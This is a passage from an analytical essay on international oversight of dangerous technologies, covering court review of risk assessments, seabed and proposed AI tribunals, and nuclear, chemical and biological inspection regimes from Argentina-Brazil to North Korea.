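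Johnson proposed that judges examine how reliable the safety assessment is. They can ask whether the underlying theory is likely to change, the calculations may contain mistakes, the reviewers were too trusting, or their jobs or loyalties influenced them. He observed that CERN's main argument for safety had changed. A 2003 report relied largely on the theory that small black holes would evaporate. After some physicists questioned this, a 2008 report argued that even stable ones would be harmless, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years and dense stars have survived them.

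A calculation by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), supports this approach. If A means that the safety argument is sound, the chance of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would then be one in 10,000, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. This is why a judge might learn more from checking the reviewers' methods than from debating their final estimate.

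A judge can't tell from Johnson's questions when to stop a project. Almost every laboratory's experts have some stake in its work, and almost any theory may change, so a judge who applied the questions strictly could halt a lot of harmless research. The questions are better suited to a milder order. A judge who doubts the reviewers could require a new assessment by people with no stake in the result, and suspend the work only if the developer refuses.

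### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

An international court can scrutinize a dangerous project only if some rule covers it. The broadest candidate is a state's duty to prevent significant harm to other states, which grew out of a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Fumes from the smelter damaged crops and trees in Washington State, and in 1935 Canada and the United States agreed to let a tribunal decide the dispute. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is "clear and convincing" evidence of the injury. It held Canada responsible for the private company's conduct, limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to monitor them. But the farmers had already suffered the damage, and both governments had consented to the case.

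The duty now applies at an earlier stage, as a duty of due diligence. A state must take reasonable measures against foreseeable risks and can breach the duty by failing to regulate a company. McIntyre explains in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* that the Pulp Mills judgment linked this diligence to notifying neighbours of new projects. A state that never investigates a risk will therefore struggle to show that it was careful.

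In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing such harm from hazardous activities. Under the articles, an activity needs the state's prior authorisation, based on a risk assessment, and the state must notify other states that the activity may affect. The articles expressly cover "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", the kind of risk the collider's critics alleged. They never became a treaty, but courts treat some of their content as customary law.

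In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. It held unanimously that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the standard of diligence is stringent. A state may breach this duty by failing to regulate private emitters. It may then have to end the breach and compensate others who can prove that the breach caused them damage. The opinion is not binding, but it weakens the argument that a danger is too diffuse, or has too many contributors, for any one state to be responsible.

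A state that hosts a developer of dangerous technology could come under this duty. The argument is easier to make for a laboratory whose virus might escape and cross a border than for an AI company. The 2001 articles cover activities that cause harm "through their physical consequences", and the leading cases concern fumes, rivers, fallout and the climate. A model that damaged a power plant abroad would have physical effects, but the damage might result from someone else's misuse of the model rather than directly from the company's actions. Judges would also need a standard of reasonable care in AI development, and states have not agreed on one. A government that had ignored a developer's own warnings would be easier to find at fault than one that had required tests and acted on the results.

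Even if the duty applied, a court would need jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, so another state would have to find a treaty that covered the dispute. The General Assembly could vote to request an advisory opinion without either country's consent. The opinion could clarify what a host state owes its neighbours before harm occurs, but it could not halt a project.

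### A court whose jurisdiction is settled in advance

The Law of the Sea Convention solved part of the jurisdiction problem for seabed mining. Its Seabed Disputes Chamber consists of 11 of the 21 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. States accept the Chamber's jurisdiction over mining disputes when they join the Convention, and companies become subject to it through their contracts with the International Seabed Authority, so neither has to consent again once a dispute has begun.

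| | International Court of Justice | Seabed Disputes Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a party | States | States, the Authority and mining contractors |
| Source of jurisdiction | Separate consent by treaty, declaration or agreement | The Convention, and contracts made under it |
| Ground for an interim order | Irreparable harm to a right | Protection of rights, or serious harm to the sea |
| Enforcement | The Security Council, if it chooses to act | Like a judgment of the highest court in each member state |

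Enforcement through national courts is particularly useful against a company, because its offices, ships and bank accounts are within their reach. The Chamber can also protect a company against its overseer, as it did in its order to the Authority concerning The Metals Company's subsidiaries. Developers may accept an inspectorate more readily if they can challenge its decisions.

The Chamber cannot replace the Authority's judgement on policy with its own or annul the Authority's rules, and it has no jurisdiction over states that stay outside the Convention. It has never dealt with a commercial mine in the international seabed, so its ability to stop one is untested.

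The best-known decision of the Seabed Disputes Chamber is a 2011 advisory opinion on what a state owes when it sponsors a mining company. The Chamber held that the sponsor must supervise the company through its own laws, take precautions when the evidence is uncertain and make sure the company assesses environmental effects. Poor countries must meet the same standard as rich ones on these points, since companies might otherwise register wherever the rules were weakest. A sponsor that has done all this is not liable for the company's mistakes, so the victims may get nothing if the company cannot pay.

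### A court for AI

Courts have had a minor role in plans for governing AI internationally. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts the proposals into seven models, such as scientific panels, bodies that enforce restrictions, and joint research centres. None of the seven is a court. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, leaves states to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

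*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI to delay superintelligent AI, includes an International AI Tribunal. It would be the judicial arm of a new treaty organisation and rule on disputes under the treaty. Its usefulness would depend on its jurisdiction, who could bring a case and what it could order.

The seabed rules offer a partial model. States could accept the tribunal's jurisdiction when they joined the treaty, and national licences could require frontier developers to accept it too. The inspectorate and member states could bring cases against a developer or its host government, and developers could appeal against the inspectorate's decisions. Individuals might be allowed to submit evidence but not to sue, so that insiders could report a danger without the tribunal being swamped with claims. The tribunal could order a developer to admit inspectors, obtain an independent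 assessment or suspend a specific activity for a limited time.

The treaty could also let judges issue some orders without proof of urgent harm. It might forbid a developer to begin a specified kind of work until inspectors had received certain documents and completed certain tests. If the developer began before then, the judges could suspend the work for breaking that condition, without having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The 1975 river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay had a weaker version of this rule, which barred construction while the two countries were negotiating. Uruguay built anyway, and the mill had been running for more than two years by the time the court confirmed the breach. An AI treaty would need to let the tribunal enforce the condition by an interim order within days or weeks.

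## Why would a reluctant party accept oversight?

Inspection agencies and courts need the consent of the states they oversee, and the states that matter most are often the least willing to give it. Governments have still consented many times, usually in return for something they wanted, such as inspections of a rival's plants, foreign technology or an end to sanctions. Others have refused inspections even when they had no forbidden weapons to hide.

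### Revealing enough, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals keep paying for weapons when both would save money by agreeing on limits. A state could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but inspectors who visit an army base to look for banned missiles will also see how well it is guarded and how much ammunition it holds. A workable agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the other side would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement.

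In their model, a state that has promised not to arm considers working on a weapon in secret for one period. If gains count equally whenever they arrive, the state keeps its promise when

[q + t × (1 − q)] × S ≥ q × G − k

q is the chance that the secret work succeeds in that period, and t is the chance that monitoring exposes work that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. G is what the state gains from having the weapon rather than being punished, and k is the cost of the work. The state loses its reward if inspectors catch it, and also if the work succeeds, because everyone then learns of the weapon.

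In an invented example, S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2. If q is 10%, monitoring must have at least a 33% chance of exposing the work. If better engineers raise q to 20%, the minimum rises to 88%. If inspectors can't get above 60% without learning enough to help an attacker, an agreement is possible for the state with the lower q but not for the one with the higher q, although both might want one.

How much inspection a state can safely accept depends on what else is at the site. Uranium enrichment plants are few and large, and many contain no military secrets. A ban on assembling bombs would be much harder to check, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing, and inspectors would have to visit many military bases. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting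 the weapon, because the inspected state could safely allow as much inspection as necessary.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain resisted inspection because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty did not want to show the "bareness of the cupboard", partly because France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

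In Iraq, no level of monitoring met both conditions. Investigators later found that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Iraq still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons work and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, so he had reason to fear what inspectors might learn about his guards. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

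Better inspection methods can sometimes reassure a party that fears exposing its secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile plants "anytime, anywhere", until its officials realised that they could not let Soviet inspectors into American plants on the same terms. The missile treaty of 1987 allowed narrower inspections at a Soviet missile plant, using equipment that included a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Managed access at chemical plants also lets inspectors check compliance while limiting what they learn about confidential work.

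Coe and Vaynman draw on internal British papers and on studies of captured Iraqi recordings, which are better evidence than public statements. They have less evidence of Soviet thinking early in the Cold War. Their argument also assumes that both sides would want a deal if they could check compliance. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before verification matters, and they sometimes aren't. Vaynman has since studied what makes them open to one. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

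### Will the reward last?

A state that can safely admit inspectors still risks losing what it was promised in return for giving up its weapons programme. The programme might take ten years to rebuild, while a new president on the other side can withdraw trade or a promise of peace in a day. Neither side can be sure that the other will keep its word once it has what it wanted, which is known as the commitment problem. Iran, for example, began applying the Additional Protocol in 2016 under an agreement that lifted sanctions, and stopped in 2021, three years after the United States left the agreement.

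Governments can reduce the problem by exchanging concessions in small steps, so that neither has much to lose at any step. They can also choose rewards that are hard to take back. A finished power station keeps producing electricity after relations worsen, though it may still need foreign fuel. But the supplier then risks the buyer keeping the power station and expelling the inspectors.

### Argentina and Brazil

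Reciprocity, in which each side opens its plants because the other does, eases both problems. In the 1970s and 1980s Argentina and Brazil each developed uranium enrichment outside IAEA safeguards, partly under military governments. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered discriminatory.

Civilian rule returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985, and the two countries' presidents began to visit each other's nuclear plants. In 1987 President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina showed President José Sarney of Brazil the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which Argentina had built in secret. That September Sarney told Alfonsín privately that Brazil could enrich uranium, and then announced it to the world. The following year Sarney invited Alfonsín to the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre.

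In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in Rio de Janeiro. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. Each country knows that if it obstructs the other's inspectors, it can expect the same treatment. The two countries and ABACC then signed an agreement with the IAEA, which also inspects the plants. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

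Argentina and Brazil accepted nuclear oversight under unusually good conditions. They had settled their main dispute, over dams on the Paraná River, in 1979, and neither expected a war with the other. Both also had large debts and wanted foreign technology. Even so, both have limited oversight. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, and the compromise let them examine pipes and valves but not the centrifuges. Neither country has adopted the Additional Protocol.

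### The American safeguards offer

In the 1960s West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries to compete with American firms. They feared that IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would cost them money and expose their industrial secrets, while their American competitors would be exempt. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all nuclear activities in the United States except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

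The burden was never equal. The United States decided which plants were eligible for inspection, and the IAEA has inspected only a few of them at a time, since it gains little from checking for diversion in a country that is allowed to have nuclear weapons. But the offer did address the complaint that American companies would escape inspection altogether.

West Germany and Japan also wanted changes to the inspections. They played a large part in negotiating the model safeguards agreement, and their objections are much of the reason it limits inspectors' working time and where they may go during routine visits. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The American agreement with the IAEA did not take effect until 1980, so both governments accepted inspection before the United States had kept its promise.

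### Technology and trade

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The United Arab Emirates shows how the exchange can work. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it gave up uranium enrichment and the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, and it brought an Additional Protocol into force the next year. A South Korean consortium then built four reactors there, using some technology that needed American export approval. The Emirates also obtained the right to ask for renegotiation if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state better terms.

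The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stay out. Since 2000 it has forbidden its members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, with states outside the treaty. This is an example of conditional market access, which lets a country or company trade only if it accepts a rule or an inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members helped to bring in the United States. The Senate was divided, and opponents called the treaty intrusive and impossible to verify. The American chemical industry's main association warned that staying out could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in export sales. On 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. The Clinton administration and many military leaders also supported the treaty, so the industry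 was not the only influence. Despite the trade limits, Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified.

### South Africa

South Africa gave up its bombs mainly because it no longer needed them. Its white minority government had built six nuclear weapons by 1989 because it feared Soviet influence and the Cuban troops in Angola. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw, and South Africa agreed to the independence of neighbouring Namibia. F. W. de Klerk became president the next year and ended the weapons programme. South Africa dismantled the bombs in secret, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and did not reveal that it had built them until March 1993.

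After South Africa disarmed, it needed inspectors because other governments might not believe it had done so. It let IAEA staff visit any site they asked about, interview people who had worked on the bombs and study the enrichment plant's old operating records. The inspectors could use those records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant should have produced. They found no sign that the country had kept material for a weapon, although they couldn't rule out errors in records that went back many years.

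De Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation, and some of his officials probably did not want a future government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bombs. An outside power could not easily have brought about the changes in the region or at home. But both changes made inspection less of a security risk, since the weapons no longer existed and the government was not expecting an invasion.

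### Libya

Libya accepted inspectors under pressure and in return for a reward. The UN had imposed sanctions over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. In March 2003 Libyan envoys approached Britain about their country's weapons programmes, and nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States followed. In October the two governments had a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy, so Libya could no longer deny that it was trying to enrich uranium. On 19 December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors.

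American aircraft removed Libya's most sensitive nuclear equipment in January 2004. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. The exchange therefore happened in steps, though Libya gave up its equipment well before it received the last reward.

Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), attribute Libya's disarmament more to diplomacy than to Muammar Gaddafi's fear after the invasion of Iraq, the explanation given by the war's supporters. The diplomacy combined pressure with limited demands, and the United States assured Libya that it wanted a change of policy rather than of regime. Libyan officials had already offered to discuss their chemical weapons in 1999, before the invasion.

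In 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, and NATO aircraft bombed them under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi that October. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's 2003 disarmament deal a trick to make the country defenceless before attacking it. NATO acted because of the uprising, not the deal, and Libya had been years away from a bomb when it agreed to disarm. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm will probably care less about NATO's reasons than about what happened to Gaddafi.

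Libya had not fully kept its side of the deal either. After Gaddafi fell, the new authorities declared hundreds of chemical munitions that his government had hidden from the OPCW.

### Two industries and two treaties

Chemical companies helped bring inspectors into their own plants. Four years after the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty, the United States rejected a similar plan for biological weapons, and much of its drug industry supported the rejection.

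The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the American delegation rejected the draft and said further changes would not make it acceptable. The other countries did not continue the negotiations without the United States.

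| | Chemical industry | Drug and biotechnology industry |
|---|---|---|
| What it was offered | A part in shaping the rules, managed access, trade with other members | Host control over routine visits, limits on their number |
| What it feared | Loss of trade secrets, and lost exports if the country stayed out | Loss of trade secrets, false suspicion of making weapons |
| Cost of having no agreement | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the United States | Very little |
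| Its position | Supported ratification | Opposed routine visits |

A test for listed chemicals reveals little about how a plant makes its products. But a drug company's most valuable secret may be a microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and a small sample could reveal either. A company wrongly suspected of making germ weapons could also lose customers. The chemical industry also had practical reasons to cooperate. Its representatives had advised negotiators for years and taken part in trial inspections, and it no longer wanted to be associated with poison gas.

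American officials complained that the biological protocol would expose secrets and that it would not catch cheats. Coe and Vaynman's two conditions explain how both objections could be true. A visit could reveal too much about a vaccine factory and still have little chance of finding a weapons laboratory, because germs grow in ordinary equipment that workers can clean within hours.

The drug industry's fears only partly explain the American decision. Officials also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls and expose research on defences against germ weapons. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a test model of a germ bomb and a small plant that could produce germs. The government described this work as defensive, but inspectors might well have asked about it.

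### Saudi Arabia in 2026

Saudi Arabia wants nuclear power and has been unwilling to accept the Additional Protocol. It also wants to produce its own reactor fuel, which would require enrichment. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said the kingdom would rather not have a nuclear weapon but would seek one if Iran got one.

Talks between the United States and Saudi Arabia stalled for more than a decade over U.S. demands about the Additional Protocol and enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The Trump administration dropped both demands, and the two countries' energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026. The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* puts the value of the reactor business at tens of billions of dollars.

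Under the agreement, the United States and Saudi Arabia will carry out a two-year study, and both must then agree in writing before enrichment can begin. A plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5%, enough for most power reactors, or up to 20% after another study. If the first study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another country after ten years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026).

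In place of the Additional Protocol there is a separate safeguards agreement that borrows some of its powers:

| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the extra powers apply | Across the country | Sites of US-Saudi nuclear work |
| Normal notice | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| Environmental samples | At locations the IAEA names | At the covered sites |
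| Access to undeclared places | Yes | Apparently not |
| Uranium mines | Included | Apparently not, if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |

Saudi Arabia's ordinary safeguards agreement still covers declared nuclear material elsewhere. The new text says only that the two governments will consult the IAEA if a visit to a covered site leaves a question unanswered. That is a serious gap, because a state is unlikely to build a secret plant on a site it shares with the Americans.

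The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, has been more positive. In September he said the agency's powers over sensitive activities would be "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol (Murphy 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). In November he called the result "very satisfactory", and the IAEA's Board approved the text, according to diplomats quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Grossi can fairly say that he gained access the agency did not have before. But he is also a candidate for UN secretary-general and needs the United States not to veto him.

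Saudi Arabia could hold out partly because it had other possible suppliers. As of July 2024, companies from China, France, Russia and South Korea were reportedly approved bidders for its first reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. The Arms Control Association doubts that Russia or China would have supplied enrichment technology. Neither has done so yet, and Russia prefers to sell fuel along with its reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's nonbinding guidelines also call for an Additional Protocol or a suitable alternative before a member sells such technology. The United States may therefore have given up more than it needed to.

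The agreement was not yet in force at the start of December. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected it to take effect later that month, because Congress had not blocked it, though the new Congress could still obstruct its implementation. President Trump has also said that it depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, a condition that isn't in the text. The United Arab Emirates have grounds to ask for the same right to enrich.

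### When the reluctant party is a great power

Most of these inducements worked because someone else had something the reluctant party needed. A great power usually has its own technology and a large home market, and it can veto UN sanctions. It may also expect to do better without rules. Carnegie Endowment's *Strengthening Enforcement* notes that the most powerful countries sometimes think they can coerce others without international law, and avoid enforcement precedents that might later limit their freedom. Companies in a great power, including AI developers, are easier to influence than its government because they need its permission to operate and may need foreign customers.

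Fear of a rival can persuade a great power to accept limits, as can the hope of gaining an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that policymakers have often pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together, and that the Nixon administration did so in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but similar talks succeeded in 1972 because by then each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, without either having to let inspectors in.

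A great power that admits inspectors can write its own exceptions. The United States excluded its military plants from its offer to accept IAEA inspections. Its law on the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The Senate also insisted that samples taken in the United States not go to foreign laboratories.

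International oversight is also easier to leave. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. No court or inspectorate could force it to resume. The United States responded by withholding its own data, so each government knew less about the other's forces. The treaty expired in February 2026.

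## Have these regimes restrained states that wanted to break them?

Nearly every state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons has kept its promise, but most probably never wanted any. Researchers therefore have to study the states that were tempted in order to learn whether oversight restrains anyone. Statistical studies suggest that the nuclear regime has kept some of these states from starting a weapons programme. When a government started one anyway, inspectors often noticed, but stopping the work depended on other governments.

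### States that never wanted the bomb

A simple comparison between members and non-members can make a treaty look very effective even when it has changed nothing. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want a bomb and will pursue one whatever they sign, and that the other 80 never will. A treaty against the bomb is joined by 76 of the states that don't want one and only 4 of the states that do. Then 5% of the 80 members pursue a bomb, compared with 80% of the 20 non-members.

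*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a selection problem. Some states joined because they had no interest in the bomb. Others wanted one but gave in to pressure from allies and the offer of nuclear technology. In still others, a later government may have regretted signing but stayed in because expelling the inspectors would have revealed its plans. The treaty restrains the second and third groups but not the first, and every member has a reason to claim that it belongs to the first.

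Of 13 quantitative studies of the treaty, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection directly. For each country in each year, such as Brazil in 1985, they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty by then. They then matched very similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. In the invented example, this method would compare the 4 members that wanted a bomb with the 16 non-members that also wanted one, and the treaty's apparent effect would disappear.

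The difference between states inside and outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty persisted in the real data. Fuhrmann and Lupu put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for states outside the treaty and 1.14% for states inside it.

The method depends on matching similar countries, but nobody can observe the most important factor, how much a government wants a bomb. Governments that want one hide their interest, so two countries that look alike in the data may differ in how much they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. Weapons programmes are few and secret, so a handful of changes to historians' estimates of when they began could alter the findings.

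The estimate also measures the effect of membership as a whole. A member accepts inspectors, but it may also receive foreign reactors and face more diplomatic pressure if it cheats, so the study can't show how much of the effect comes from inspection.

### The threat of sanctions

From 1976 the United States made military and economic support conditional on a country giving up the bomb, and Congress wrote such conditions into law. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of losing this support worked mainly on governments that never lost it.

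His reasoning also depends on a selection effect. A government that relies heavily on American trade and protection will expect sanctions to hurt, so it doesn't start a weapons programme. Only isolated governments go ahead, and sanctions have little effect on them. Suppose that ten governments want a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters eight. The United States sanctions the other two, and both carry on. A count of the sanctions imposed will show two failures and no successes, although the policy prevented eight of the ten programmes.

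Nicholas Miller of Brown University looked for these hidden successes in data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. If he is right, dependence on the United States should have made states less likely to seek a bomb once the threat became credible in the late 1970s, and his results fit that prediction. The pattern over time fits too. Miller wrote that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and that only a couple had begun one since.

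Sanctions mostly failed against programmes already under way. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) makes an exception for dependent governments that had underestimated the risk of sanctions, such as Taiwan's. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, defected to the United States with evidence of secret weapons work, and the United States made Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved.

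Critics accept much of this but question how much credit Washington deserves. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book, Julia Macdonald notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports at about the same time. A country that gave up on the bomb in 1980 may have feared sanctions or been unable to buy the equipment. Andrew Coe adds that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. If Moscow had armed its friends with nuclear weapons, Washington could hardly have kept its own friends from getting them too, so the policy depended on tacit cooperation between the two.

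Miller's comparison over time counts against the rival explanation that protection by the United States alone made American allies more cautious after 1976, since they were already protected before then. But a threat of sanctions works only if a government expects someone to notice what it is doing.

### A ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is the clearest example of a state breaking a ban that nobody checked. Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and helped to look after the treaty as one of its three depositaries. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons behind a front of civilian drug and vaccine research. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

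In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States publicly said it suspected a leak, but it had no right to inspect the site. The Biological Weapons Convention allowed it to complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 they reported that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

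The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four institutes in January 1991, but their hosts had cleaned the equipment and would not let them into some rooms. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed. Further visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories.

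Inspectors might have missed the programme too, since germs can be grown in ordinary factory equipment. But routine visits would at least have forced Biopreparat to keep hiding its weapons work from visiting experts, and would have given other governments a lawful way to investigate the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

### Iraq

Iraq also had a biological programme, much smaller than the Soviet one, and inspectors found it within about four years. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Inspectors had unusually wide powers to go anywhere, seize documents and interview scientists, and Iraq could not freely sell its oil until it had complied.

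Iraq cheated from the start. In September 1991 inspectors in Baghdad found papers on the design of a nuclear weapon. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi troops held them in a car park for four days. Iraq also denied for years that it had made biological weapons. UNSCOM learned from foreign suppliers that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. This was far more than Iraq's hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons, but it admitted putting them into bombs and missiles only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected the next month.

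By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and demolished Iraq's main biological weapons factory. But in the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons itself and kept poor records, so it later had no convincing way to show that they were gone. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them, and Saddam didn't let inspectors back in for almost four years.

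Saddam Hussein readmitted inspectors in November 2002 under threat of invasion. In less than four months, the UN team carried out more than 700 inspections and had Iraq destroy about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. It found no weapons of mass destruction at the sites that American and British intelligence had suggested. The IAEA reported on 7 March 2003 that it had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The invasion began on 20 March. American investigators later searched the country and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

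Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can disarm a government against its will. But they did so in a defeated country, backed by repeated threats of force and by sanctions that caused great hardship to civilians. Inspectors in a powerful state could not count on such conditions. Disarmament also did not protect Iraq from invasion, because the American and British governments did not believe the inspectors' reports.

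### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. It told them that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. IAEA laboratories analysed dust and samples from the plant at Yongbyon. After separation, plutonium produces another element, americium, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was separated. The dates suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and therefore had produced more than it had declared.

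American satellite photographs also showed two sites where the plant's waste might be hidden. In 1993 North Korea refused the IAEA's demand to inspect them and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but China opposed sanctions and the Council merely urged the country to cooperate. In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. The American government considered bombing the plant.

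Under the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let inspectors monitor them in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years, but during that time North Korea was secretly buying enrichment technology, partly from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The agreement collapsed after the United States confronted North Korea about this in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

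CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no state has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea, the only state to have withdrawn, may have secretly separated enough plutonium for a bomb while still a member, which slightly weakens that record. Inspectors gave more than 13 years' warning of North Korea's bomb. Other governments used some of that time to delay it, but they never agreed on a way to stop it.

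### Syria

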